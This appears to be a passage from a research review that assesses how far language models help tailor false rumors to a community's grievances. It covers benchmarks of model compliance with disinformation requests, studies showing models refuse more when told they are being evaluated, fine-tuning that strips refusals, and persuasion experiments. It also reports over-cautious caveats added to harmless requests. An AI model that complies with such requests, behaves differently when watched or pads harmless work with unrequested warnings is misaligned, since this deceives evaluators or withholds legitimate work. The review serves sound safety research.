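Giving every model the same dated set of local articles instead tests whether it can pick out what people are worried about from material that contains the answer. Other researchers can repeat this test exactly, but old articles in the set can mislead models. When Phan and Nguyen supplied one passage from before the reform and one from after it, seven small models that had not known of the change gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, and labeling the passages with dates lowered that rate by at most 4 percentage points. Five models that already knew of the change gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time, though they also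 differed from the other seven in size or maker.

Testing a model with web search comes closest to what an operator would use, but the results depend on the search engine as well as the model, and they change from day to day. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) contains 14,782 questions about 526 American counties, drawn from census data, local news and local forums on Reddit. On the questions without numerical answers, search raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5% to 56.8% but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 35.6%. Both models are well over a year old, and current ones may use search much better. Gaps in the online material are a more lasting problem. Gao and colleagues note that search engines index county newsletters and neighborhood forums incompletely, and that rural counties leave little trace online. The benchmark's news articles also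 date from 2020 and 2021, so much of it tests local knowledge but not whether that knowledge is current. *MAPLE* (2026) extends this kind of test to 17 countries with 18,700 questions, all drawn from news in English.

### Asking a model to answer as the residents

A survey of Marlbeck costs money, and some researchers have asked whether a model could fill it in for the residents. If it could, an operator would have a cheap private poll of any community. Argyle and colleagues began this work with *Out of One, Many* (2023). They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer political questions in the role of people described in a large American election survey. The method became known as silicon sampling. Wang (2026) reports in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* that the relationships among GPT-3's answers resembled those among the real respondents'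 answers.

Bisbee and colleagues replied in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). According to Wang's summary, the simulated answers varied too little, shifted with the wording of the prompt, and produced different statistical relationships from the human data. The lack of variety is especially damaging for measuring grievances, because a model that gives every resident the typical answer will miss a worry that a fifth of them share.

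Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a survey of about 60,000 Americans on 84 policy questions. They divided people into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. When the model played a member of a group 20 times, it often chose the same answer every time. When they asked it to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each answer, it came closer to the survey results in 77% of cases. Its estimates of average opinion were worst for very conservative groups. Race and gender made little difference, but the only racial categories were white and non-white.

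The gaps in accuracy are larger when groups are defined more finely. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore in which simulation was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

Wang tested whether such simulations contain any knowledge of individuals. Two small, older models answered 42 questions in the role of real respondents from 30 European countries. When the better model was given only gender, age and birth year, its country averages did not correlate with the real ones (the median correlation was −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding more personal details did not consistently improve it. Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real individuals stayed below 0.03 in all four main versions of the test.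 Labeling the ends of the answer scale with words raised it to about 0.08 on the 22 questions where Wang tried this, but a simple statistical formula using five demographic facts reached 0.21. The model overestimated the average answer in every country, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria, with no clear regional pattern. Estimating a country's average from those of its neighbors, without any model, gave errors less than a third as large.

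Newer models have not closed the gap. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured how far each real American's full set of 100 answers was from the nearest simulated set. In the main tests, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer at random from the real percentages. In extra tests, gpt-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the main six, but still worse than a statistical model that also reproduced how pairs of answers go together. Both comparison programs had access to the real survey data, so they show what good coverage looks like but are not fair competitors. Still, combinations of opinion matter here, because an operator who wants to link the ward closure to distrust of the council needs to know whether the residents worried about the closure also distrust the council.

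Models do much better when they are given the missing information. Wang cites work in which simulated people, built from interviews or survey self-reports, matched the real people's answers 82–86% as consistently as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), accuracy depended on whether the model received real survey figures for people's own willingness to act. An operator with good local data may get useful estimates from a model that has little information of its own about the town. Most of this research concerns fairly stable attitudes. A town's mood in the days after an attack is more like opinion during an election campaign, whose rapid shifts *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) contrasts with such stable attitudes.

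### Why translating an English test falls short

Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Anecdoctoring* from local fact-checks rather than from a translated English list of false claims. They collected 9,815 articles published between January 2022 and December 2024, leaving out claims that the fact-checkers had found true. The articles covered India in English (3,337) and Hindi (3,199), and the United States in English (2,633) and Spanish (646).

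They then converted each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar claims have similar numbers, and used a program to group the claims into clusters. They treated each of the 501 clusters as a broader narrative and discarded one-off claims. For each narrative, a model extracted the people, places and groups involved and the links between them.

None of the five people who appeared most often in the Indian narratives were among the top five in the American ones. Within each country, the lists for the two languages overlapped strongly. The most prominent groups reflected religious divisions in India and party divisions in the United States. When Cuevas and colleagues clustered all the claims together, most of the claims in 95% of the clusters came from a single combination of country and language.

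A Hindi translation of an American test would thus mostly cover American politicians and disputes. A model could do badly on it and still know Indian grievances well, or the reverse. Some of the separation arises because national fact-checkers mostly check claims about their own country, but that is also a reason to start from local material. The method can take in new fact-checks as they appear, but an archive that ends in 2024 can't show what people are worried about today, and a country is much coarser than a town as a unit of analysis. Some clusters, such as those about pyramids and aliens, do not obviously express a grievance.

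### Languages with less training text

The American and Indian languages in that study are all fairly well represented in training data. Schroeder and colleagues review evaluations that found large and uneven gaps between English and African languages in knowledge, reasoning and writing. They attribute the gaps partly to scarce text and partly to poor handling of some scripts. The evaluations measured general ability, so they give only indirect evidence about models' knowledge of grievances. A model may write grammatical Bambara, a major language of Mali, without having been trained on any text about a dispute in a particular Malian town. French text in the training data may also cover the dispute even if the model writes Bambara badly.

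Weak performance should not be treated as protection. Schroeder and colleagues describe a "double asymmetry" in which the shortage of data that hampers automated campaigns in a language also hampers the moderation and fact-checking tools meant to catch them. An operator can get around the shortage by switching to a dominant regional language or by working with local people who already know what the population is worried about.

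## Whether models agree to write false claims about a particular place

An operator who already knows that Marlbeck is worried about its maternity ward still needs someone to write the false story, and a language model may decline. Compliance tests measure how often models decline. This rate reflects the models' propensity and depends heavily on how the tester words the request and scores the answer.

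### How a compliance test works

The tester collects claims and asks a model to write text promoting each one. The tester usually words each request in several ways, from a bare instruction to one with a cover story. Because there may be thousands of answers, a second language model, called the judge, labels each answer as compliance or refusal. People then label a sample of the answers to check the judge.

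A judge that labels 90% of answers correctly, whether they comply or refuse, can still greatly overstate a low compliance rate. If a model writes 5 of 100 requested items, the judge will count about 14, almost three times the true number, because it mistakes nearly 10 of the 95 refusals for compliance. If the model writes 80, the judge will count about 74, a much smaller relative error.

Real judges also do better on some models than on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges, when checked against 6,442 human-verified samples, substantially overestimated how often attacks on models' safeguards succeeded, and that a judge validated on one model's answers could do worse on another's. People also disagree with each other. In *MUSE* (2026), agreement on whether an answer complied fully was 0.61 between judge and human and 0.56 between two humans, on a scale where 0 is chance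 and 1 is perfect. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes the precaution of using two judges from different model families, so that they are less likely to share the same bias.

Models may also behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares four models in English and Indian languages. In every language, every model refused harmful requests more often when told it was being evaluated than when told it was in ordinary use. The English refusal rate for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 71.9% to 87.9%. Refusal rates measured in an obvious test may therefore be higher than those in ordinary use.

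### Claims from state media

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests models on claims that are circulating now. Its monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Software extracts claims that would be harmful if many people believed them, and removes repeats. One model scores how harmful each claim would be if it were false, and another checks it against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. Each week the benchmark samples 50 claims and presents them to the tested models in four framings. The scores exclude claims that the fact-check found true. Because the claims change every week, a developer cannot raise a model's score for long by training it on old ones.

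Some of the remaining claims are unverifiable rather than false, and others are predictions, such as the claim that Ukraine cannot win. Quelle and colleagues accept this because they want to know if a model will help a state's campaign, whether or not a particular claim is true.

The judge, a model from the French company Mistral, sorts the claims in the resulting posts into three categories:

- Amplified: the post makes the claim more harmful, for example by adding fake citations or new consequences.
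- Preserved: the post restates the claim as given.
- Attenuated: the claim is still there, but most or all of what made it harmful is gone.

An answer counts as compliance if it amplifies or preserves the claim. The integrity score is the percentage of all answers that do neither, so it includes posts that attenuate the claim as well as refusals. In the July 2026 results, integrity ranged from 9.3% to 91.0% across 17 models from 8 providers. The table shows percentages for seven of these models, with results on two sets of control claims in the last two columns.

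| Model (provider) | Integrity | Amplified | Attenuated | Wrote a post | Complied: harmless claims | Complied: China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 91.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 19.1 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 86.8 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 55.8 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 74.7 | 0.7 | 13.7 | 52.8 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 55.5 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 100.0 | 95 | 77 |
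| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 33.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 75.7 | 96 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 24.4 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 86.9 | 99 | 92 |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 9.3 | 62.2 | 6.9 | 99.9 | 96 | 98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but more than a third of its posts had lost most of the harmful content, so integrity is not the same as refusal. Ministral 14B usually made the claim worse. Mistral's models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) all complied about 90% of the time, so size explained little. Across models, compliance was highest for the most direct request, so an operator would often not have needed a cover story.

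The judge agreed with human labels on compliance 92.3% of the time and on the exact category 84.6% of the time. Its errors are probably not spread evenly. If they were, a model that never complied would still appear to comply 7.7% of the time, which is close to Haiku's 9.0%. But an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored near 3%, so the judge cannot have wrongly counted more than about that share of its answers as compliant. Even so, differences of a few points among the top models mean little, particularly as some models had answered about 1,100 requests and others over 6,000. The gap between the top and bottom models is much too large for judge error to explain.

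### Caution and censorship

A model can earn a high integrity score by recognizing harmful claims or by avoiding politics. To distinguish these explanations, Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics. Haiku complied only 70% of the time, because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge counted as attenuation. Some of its high score therefore reflects general caution. It still separated the two kinds of claim well, with compliance 61 percentage points higher for harmless claims than for those from state media. The difference was 51 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 for Ministral 14B, which complied with almost every request.

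The other control set contained 50 well-supported claims critical of China, including the claim that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of the requests for these claims. Kimi K3's compliance rate fell from 88% to 24%, partly because its provider's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests before the model could answer. The rate for GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, hardly changed.

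*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In that study, an earlier Kimi model refused 84.7% of the time on Chinese subjects and 11.1% of the time on foreign ones. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) concludes instead that refusal patterns do not differ across countries, but it tested older models, including several Western ones.

Quelle and colleagues conclude that political filtering inflates some Chinese models' scores. The control shows that a filter exists, but not how much it raises the scores. Many of the main claims come from Russian and Iranian sources and may not mention China, and DeepSeek V4 Flash still agreed to write two thirds of the main claims. Comparing refusal rates for claims that mention China and claims that don't would give a better estimate of the filter's effect.

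Developers also run their own paired tests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that, across 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. Those figures are much higher than the 70% that Claude models scored on harmless claims in InfoOpsBench, but the models and requests differ. The scoring may differ too, since one tester might accept a post with unwanted advice attached and another might fail it.

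### The same falsehood in eight languages

All the InfoOpsBench requests are in English, and their claims come from state media. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) built GlobalLies from falsehoods that local fact-checkers had debunked. These had spread in 2025 in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and Arab countries. A researcher native to each region chose claims that could do harm. The team turned them into 440 requests for articles and translated each into English, Arabic, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish, Farsi and Urdu. Native speakers then labeled the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, both now well out of date.

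Compliance was high almost everywhere, but the language of the request often made a large difference. Llama wrote 69% of the articles about Nigeria when asked in English and all of them when asked in Nepali. GPT-4o wrote 77% of the articles about Cameroon when asked in English and all of them when asked in Urdu. Khan and colleagues conclude that models comply least when the request is in English or the subject is American, but some of their detailed figures don't fit that pattern. Averaged over the eight regions, Llama complied about as often in French (79%) as in English (80%). In English, GPT-4o wrote 84% of the falsehoods about the United States and 77% of those about Nigeria.

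GPT-4o was also unusually reluctant in Igbo, with rates between 45% and 68% for seven of the eight regions. This may reflect a lack of ability more than a safeguard. According to *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), refusals made up 70% of small models' harmless answers to harmful requests in English, but only 23–61% in six other languages. In those languages, more of the harmless answers were failures to understand or write the language. Refusals remained the largest group for bigger models, so the reason for GPT-4o's reluctance is uncertain.

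A model that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily written something usable. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that four small models refused 83–100% of harmful requests in English but only 5–60% in Somali. Some of the Somali answers that weren't refusals may still have been useless to an operator. A multilingual test therefore needs a separate label for failed answers. It also needs harmless requests in every language, because models sometimes refuse those too. In *IndicSafe* (2026), one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

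Adapting a model to a community does not reliably protect that community from disinformation. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) found that a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the prompts were in Russian, while a Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly.

### Changing only the place

This comparison of Nepal with Nigeria is not quite fair, because each region contributed different falsehoods. Khan and colleagues therefore replaced the names in their requests with names from 195 countries. Llama answered nearly 670,000 of these requests. In English, it complied 65.6% of the time for the United States and 83.3% for Eswatini, in southern Africa.

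Compliance tended to be higher for countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income. The correlation in English was −0.36, so the index accounts for about 13% of the variation in compliance between countries. Predicted compliance falls by less than 5 percentage points as the score rises from 0.4 to 0.95, which is nearly the whole range. Khan and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship in Nepali, Farsi or Urdu. Llama judged its own answers in this part of the study, and in an earlier check its labels matched those of humans about 90% of the time, though less often in Igbo.

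Compliance depended more on the type of target than on the country. In English, Llama complied with 41% of requests about public figures, 58% about political figures, 77% about countries and 88% about religious groups. If this holds for other models, safeguards are weakest for rumors that turn one group against another, the most common kind in Knapp's wartime collection. However, the claims also differed between these categories, and only 19 of the 440 templates had a blank for a religious group.

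This method measures whether a model will name a place in a false article, but not whether the article fits the place, which is a serious limitation for studying tailoring. For example, a model could insert Eswatini's name into a falsehood from Nepal even if nobody in Eswatini is worried about its subject.

### Checking the facts before writing

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a web search could stop the model from writing falsehoods. Their system turned each request into a search query, retrieved five documents and used a model to check whether they supported the claim. If the documents contradicted it, the system was meant to refuse. With this check, the model wrote up to 53% fewer false articles.

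The model also blocked many true claims. On 440 false and 400 true claims, its accuracy ranged from 44% for claims about Cameroon in Turkish to 84% for claims about Turkey in Farsi. A system that called everything false would have scored 52%. Khan and colleagues suggest that the model often treated a lack of clear support as evidence against a claim.

New local rumors are particularly hard to check by searching because there may be little to find about them. Before the police denied the false name given for the Southport suspect, a search would probably have found no authoritative source that contradicted it. A cautious system might have refused to write about the name, but it would also have refused to write about many true but unconfirmed reports.

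### Counting attempts to persuade

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests models with conversations instead of articles. An attempt is any content that appears to aim at shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. The tested model talks for three rounds with a simulated target that initially doubts a statement, and a judge then decides whether each of the model's messages was an attempt. The 600 statements range from harmless facts through conspiracy theories to serious crimes.

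GPT-4o tried to persuade the target on 59 of 100 clearly harmful topics, although it refused all 100 when asked to help with the act itself. A test of direct help would have missed most of this behavior. The judge model agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample that left out plain refusals. Kowal and colleagues also had five models judge the same conversations, and the resulting estimates of GPT-4o's attempt rate on these topics ranged from 56% to 65%. The judges were much worse at grading how strong an attempt was, so the test records only whether a model made one.

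*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the clearly harmful statements. But they refused only 15–20% of requests about conspiracy theories and about undermining human control of AI, up from about 0% for earlier models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost everything, except that its compliance rate on the clearly harmful topics fell from about 90% with a low reasoning setting to 25% with a high one. The setting made no difference to the other two models. All three companies have since released newer models.

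The conspiracy figure is more informative about false rumors than the violent crime figure, because a developer can get a model to almost never argue for murder while it will still usually argue for a conspiracy theory.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, defend counting attempts to persuade instead of their effects. Experiments on people are expensive, and researchers cannot ethically try to talk participants into terrorism. Simulated targets are a poor substitute for people. An attempt that fails on one audience may work on another, and with the most serious crimes even rare success would do great harm.

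These are good reasons to measure attempts, but attempts don't show how much a model changes what people believe or do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in a study of 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using conversations about policy, finance and health. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained manipulative tactics when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed people's policy views and actions about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, though that is only a correlation. The study did not test models writing campaign material, so it cannot establish what effect a willing model's rumors would have. Quelle and colleagues likewise say that InfoOpsBench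 measures propensity, not efficacy.

### From willingness to danger

A model's compliance rate alone doesn't show how dangerous it is. A model that refuses most requests may still be highly capable, as in the Marlbeck example, which is why some tests of whole campaigns use helpful-only variants. An operator can also choose the most compliant model available, so the average across the 17 models matters less than the fact that several comply with most requests.

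Refusals can also disappear after release. When Kowal and colleagues trained GPT-4o further to remove its safeguards, its refusal rates on five kinds of clearly harmful topic fell from between 9% and 39% to at most 2%. They used OpenAI's customization service, which OpenAI can monitor or close. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because anyone can download the model's files. The model's published refusal rate describes the version the developer released, which may not be the one an operator uses.

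A high rate of agreement may partly reflect a lack of information. The models in InfoOpsBench had no web search, and many of the claims were probably newer than their training data, so the models may have had no way to identify those claims as false. Better information would help prevent such posts, but not posts that a model would write even if it could identify the claim as false.

The main limitation of these tests as evidence about tailoring is that the tester always supplies the statement to promote. In InfoOpsBench, state media have already decided what to allege and whom to blame. In GlobalLies, the original falsehoods had already spread in the places they came from. Restating such a claim is much easier than working out which false claim would suit a particular community. The Ministral models tended to invent additional details, but the judge recorded whether these made the claim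 more harmful, not whether they suited any audience.

Asking a model to invent the claim could also change how often it refuses, because the request is then openly for a falsehood, while a request to write up a supplied claim can look like ordinary publicity work. In Marlbeck, testers could give a model the full claim in some requests, only the residents' grievance in others, and only the name of the town in the rest. They would record refusals for each version and have residents rate how well each text fits the town, without knowing which request produced it. If compliance or fit fell sharply when the model had to invent the claim, results from tests like InfoOpsBench and GlobalLies would overstate what the model contributes to a tailored rumor.

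## Whether tailoring a message to its audience makes it work better

A model may agree to write a false story about Marlbeck's maternity ward but produce one that would work no better there than in any other town. Most experiments on whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive have used political arguments, not rumors. In the largest experiments, personalizing the argument moved opinions by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, though some smaller studies suggest a larger effect.

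### Three kinds of tailoring

Researchers use the word "tailoring" for at least three practices, which require different information:

- Trait tailoring fits a message to a person's lasting psychological characteristics. Two neighbors in Marlbeck would get different texts if one loves novelty and the other prefers what is familiar.
- Demographic tailoring fits a message to a category such as age, religion or party. A retired conservative in Marlbeck would get the same text as a retired conservative 200 miles away.
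- Grievance tailoring fits a message to what a community is worried about now. Everyone in Marlbeck would get the text about the maternity ward, and the text would lose its point if the ward were safe again.

Trait and demographic tailoring usually keep the subject fixed and change the arguments or the tone. Grievance tailoring largely consists of choosing the subject.

### The crossed design

The cleanest way to measure a tailoring effect is a crossed design, in which testers write one message for group A and another for group B, then show each message to both groups.

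tailoring effect = mean outcome in matched cells − mean outcome in mismatched cells

Suppose Osterby, another invented town, is worried about its flood defenses. Testers take one false claim about a regional authority that serves both towns and write two texts promoting it, one built around the ward and one around the flood defenses. Half the participants in each town read each text. The table shows how much each text raises belief in the claim, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with residents of the same town who read a neutral notice.

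| | Marlbeck readers | Osterby readers |
|---|---|---|
| Text written for Marlbeck | 8 | 2 |
| Text written for Osterby | 6 | 4 |

The matched cells average (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 and the mismatched cells average (2 + 6) / 2 = 4, so the tailoring effect is 2 points. A tester with only the Marlbeck text would have compared 8 with 2 and reported an effect of 6 points, mostly because people in Marlbeck respond more strongly to both texts. Showing both texts in Marlbeck alone would avoid this error, but a better-written text could be mistaken for a better-fitted one. The crossed design cancels out differences in both how strongly each population responds and how well each text is written.

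The example works because both texts promote the same claim. If they promoted different claims, Marlbeck residents might already half believe the claim about the ward, and the testers would need a neutral group for each claim in each town.

It takes a lot of people to detect an effect this small. Assume that individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. The testers want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. In each of the two pooled conditions, matched and mismatched, they need

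n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 2² ≈ 3,500 people

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. That makes about 7,000 participants, half of them from Marlbeck. For an effect of 1 point, the testers would need four times as many. Asking for people's opinions beforehand reduces the number. If answers before and after reading have a correlation of 0.7, about 1,800 people per condition are enough.

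An operator may care more about how the tailored text compares with the best untailored text, because the untailored text requires no information about the town.

### Texts that look tailored

Some researchers have measured how tailored a text looks, which is much easier than measuring its effect. In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AI-TRAITS, a collection of about 1.6 million texts from eight models that were current in late 2024. They asked the models for versions of 324 false narratives aimed at 150 personas, or invented readers. Each persona combined one of six countries, one of five generations and one of five political orientations. The texts were in English, Russian, Portuguese or Hindi, depending on the country. Overall, the models complied slightly more often when a request named an audience (82%) than when it did not (78%).

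A judge model checked whether each text reflected the persona's country, generation and politics. On average, texts from xAI's Grok-2 reflected 91% of these attributes, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, 72% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 41% for Vicuna, a small open-weight model. Country was the easiest attribute for every model, and generation was usually the hardest. Mistral's model, for example, reflected the country in 93% of its texts and the generation in 30%. Scores also varied by language, and the best score was 76% in Hindi, compared with 97% in English.

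These percentages are rough. When two people labeled the same text as personalized or not, their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.10 for Hindi to 0.48 for Portuguese, where 1 is perfect. The judge model was checked against these human labels, so it can hardly be shown to be more reliable than they are. The country score may also reward texts that only name a country's cities and people, without mentioning anything people there worry about. Leite and colleagues found that tailored texts mentioned more people, places and organizations (2.05 per text, against 1.51) and used more persuasion techniques (4.28, against 3.01). Texts for baby boomers appealed to memory, and texts for Generation Z used internet slang. The study did not measure whether any of this affected readers.

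*Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024) tested seven broader audiences: students, parents, seniors, rural residents, urban residents, European conservatives and European liberals. Six models produced 2,268 articles based on six false narratives. Some requests named no audience, some named one of the groups, and some also described the group in detail. Three models then scored how well the articles fit their audience, from 0 to 3. When they did not refuse, all but one older model mostly produced articles that scored as well personalized. Detailed descriptions improved the scores. Articles for European conservatives scored highest, and those for students and urban residents scored lowest.

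Human and model scores agreed better here than in AI-TRAITS. On 109 articles, the average score from five people correlated at 0.76 with the average from three models. But the five people were on the research team and knew the group descriptions, which drew on European stereotypes. A high score therefore shows that an article matches a stereotype of, for example, rural Europeans, but actual rural Europeans might find the article unconvincing or insulting.

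*Ψ-Bench* (June 2026) is a benchmark that gives one score for how closely an argument is adapted to a particular person and another for whether that person's attitude changed by the end of the conversation, so an argument can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Demographic data in a single message

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) comes closest to a crossed test. It tested demographic tailoring on 8,587 Americans, using OpenAI's GPT-4 as it stood in July 2023. Participants gave ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, location, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. Some participants read a message based on their real attributes, some read one based on incorrect attributes, and some read an untailored one. A control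 group read nothing.

| Issue | Correct attributes | Incorrect attributes | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, correctly tailored messages raised support over the control group by 1.71 percentage points more than incorrectly tailored ones and 1.37 points less than the untailored message, but chance could explain either difference. The study found, however, that incorrect tailoring did worse than no tailoring. Tailoring to each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

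This is weaker evidence against a tailoring effect than the sample size suggests, because only a tenth of participants, around 860 people, were assigned incorrect attributes. If answers varied as much as in the Marlbeck example, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 3 points but not one of 2. On NATO, correct tailoring beat incorrect tailoring by 4.66 points, which suggests that the effect depends on the issue.

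Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for the result. The best arguments on these issues may appeal to almost everyone, GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or it may reduce a group to its most common opinion and write something stereotyped. The third explanation would be consistent with evidence that models playing survey respondents give too many typical answers. Participants also barely noticed the tailoring. Those who received correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who received untailored ones to say the message would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

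### Personality and rated persuasiveness

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested tailoring to one trait, openness to experience (the tendency to seek out new things), and got more positive results. In two studies, 440 and 804 British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten real political ads from Facebook on a five-point scale. A language model had estimated how strongly each ad would appeal to open people, so the researchers could calculate the mismatch between each person and each ad. In two further studies of about 800 people each, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote ads to suit people with high or low openness.

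For each standard deviation of mismatch, ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 for the real ads and by 0.03 for ChatGPT's ads. The fall of 0.01 for GPT-3's ads was not statistically significant. The matching effect was therefore smaller for AI-written ads than for human-written ones, even though ChatGPT's ads were explicitly meant to match. Simchon and colleagues call the effects small but argue that they could matter at scale. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch moved 2,490 more people out of 100,000 past the middle of the rating scale. Those people would rate the ad as persuasive, but it might not change their minds.

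The same research group later tested whether a warning could counter the effect. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a pop-up warning with ads tailored to their personality. The tailored ads kept an advantage even with the warning (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

The contrast between these results and those for demographics led to a dispute. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that a handful of demographic facts is too crude, and that tailoring needs rich psychological data. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that demographics strongly shape political attitudes and that real campaigns can get this information much more easily than personality scores. They also noted that several of the studies supporting the opposing view had not directly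 measured attitude change. Both sides agreed that the null result does not rule out a benefit from better tailoring.

### The debate experiment and its correction

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known positive result. Nine hundred participants debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of moving participants toward its side than a human opponent without it.

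That figure combines the advantage of using GPT-4 with the advantage of having the data. To isolate the effect of tailoring, we need to compare GPT-4 given the data with GPT-4 without it. The original article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (2026), published that September, corrects a calculation error in that result. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with the data (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07), and the researchers now say that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage for personalization.

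The change in p-value from 0.04 to 0.07 crosses the usual threshold but is a small change in the evidence. The wide interval is a bigger problem, because with only 150 debates in each GPT-4 condition, the result is compatible with anything from no benefit to more than a doubling of the odds. Human opponents did not gain a detectable advantage from the same data. The study also gave no opponent incorrect data, so it cannot separate the benefit of a message that fits its audience from the effect of merely asking a model to personalize.

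### The "levers" experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three much larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and several universities ran them. A model tried to persuade each participant in the treatment groups of a position on a randomly chosen issue, in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

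The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. In the first, the model received the participant's initial opinion and a written explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that included this information along with demographic and political facts. In the third, a separate scoring model used the same data to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies. The average gain from personalization was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method gained more than 1 point in any experiment.

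Other changes mostly made a larger difference:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Personalization, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Scoring model chooses replies, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Scoring model chooses replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
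| Conversation in place of a written message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training and the choice of instructions matter more than personalization. Training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and instructing the model to use facts increased it by 27%, from 8.34 to 10.60 points. For the commercial models, though, the scoring model added only slightly more than personalization did on average. Two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.50 points, so ordinary changes in a developer's training can matter much more than either.

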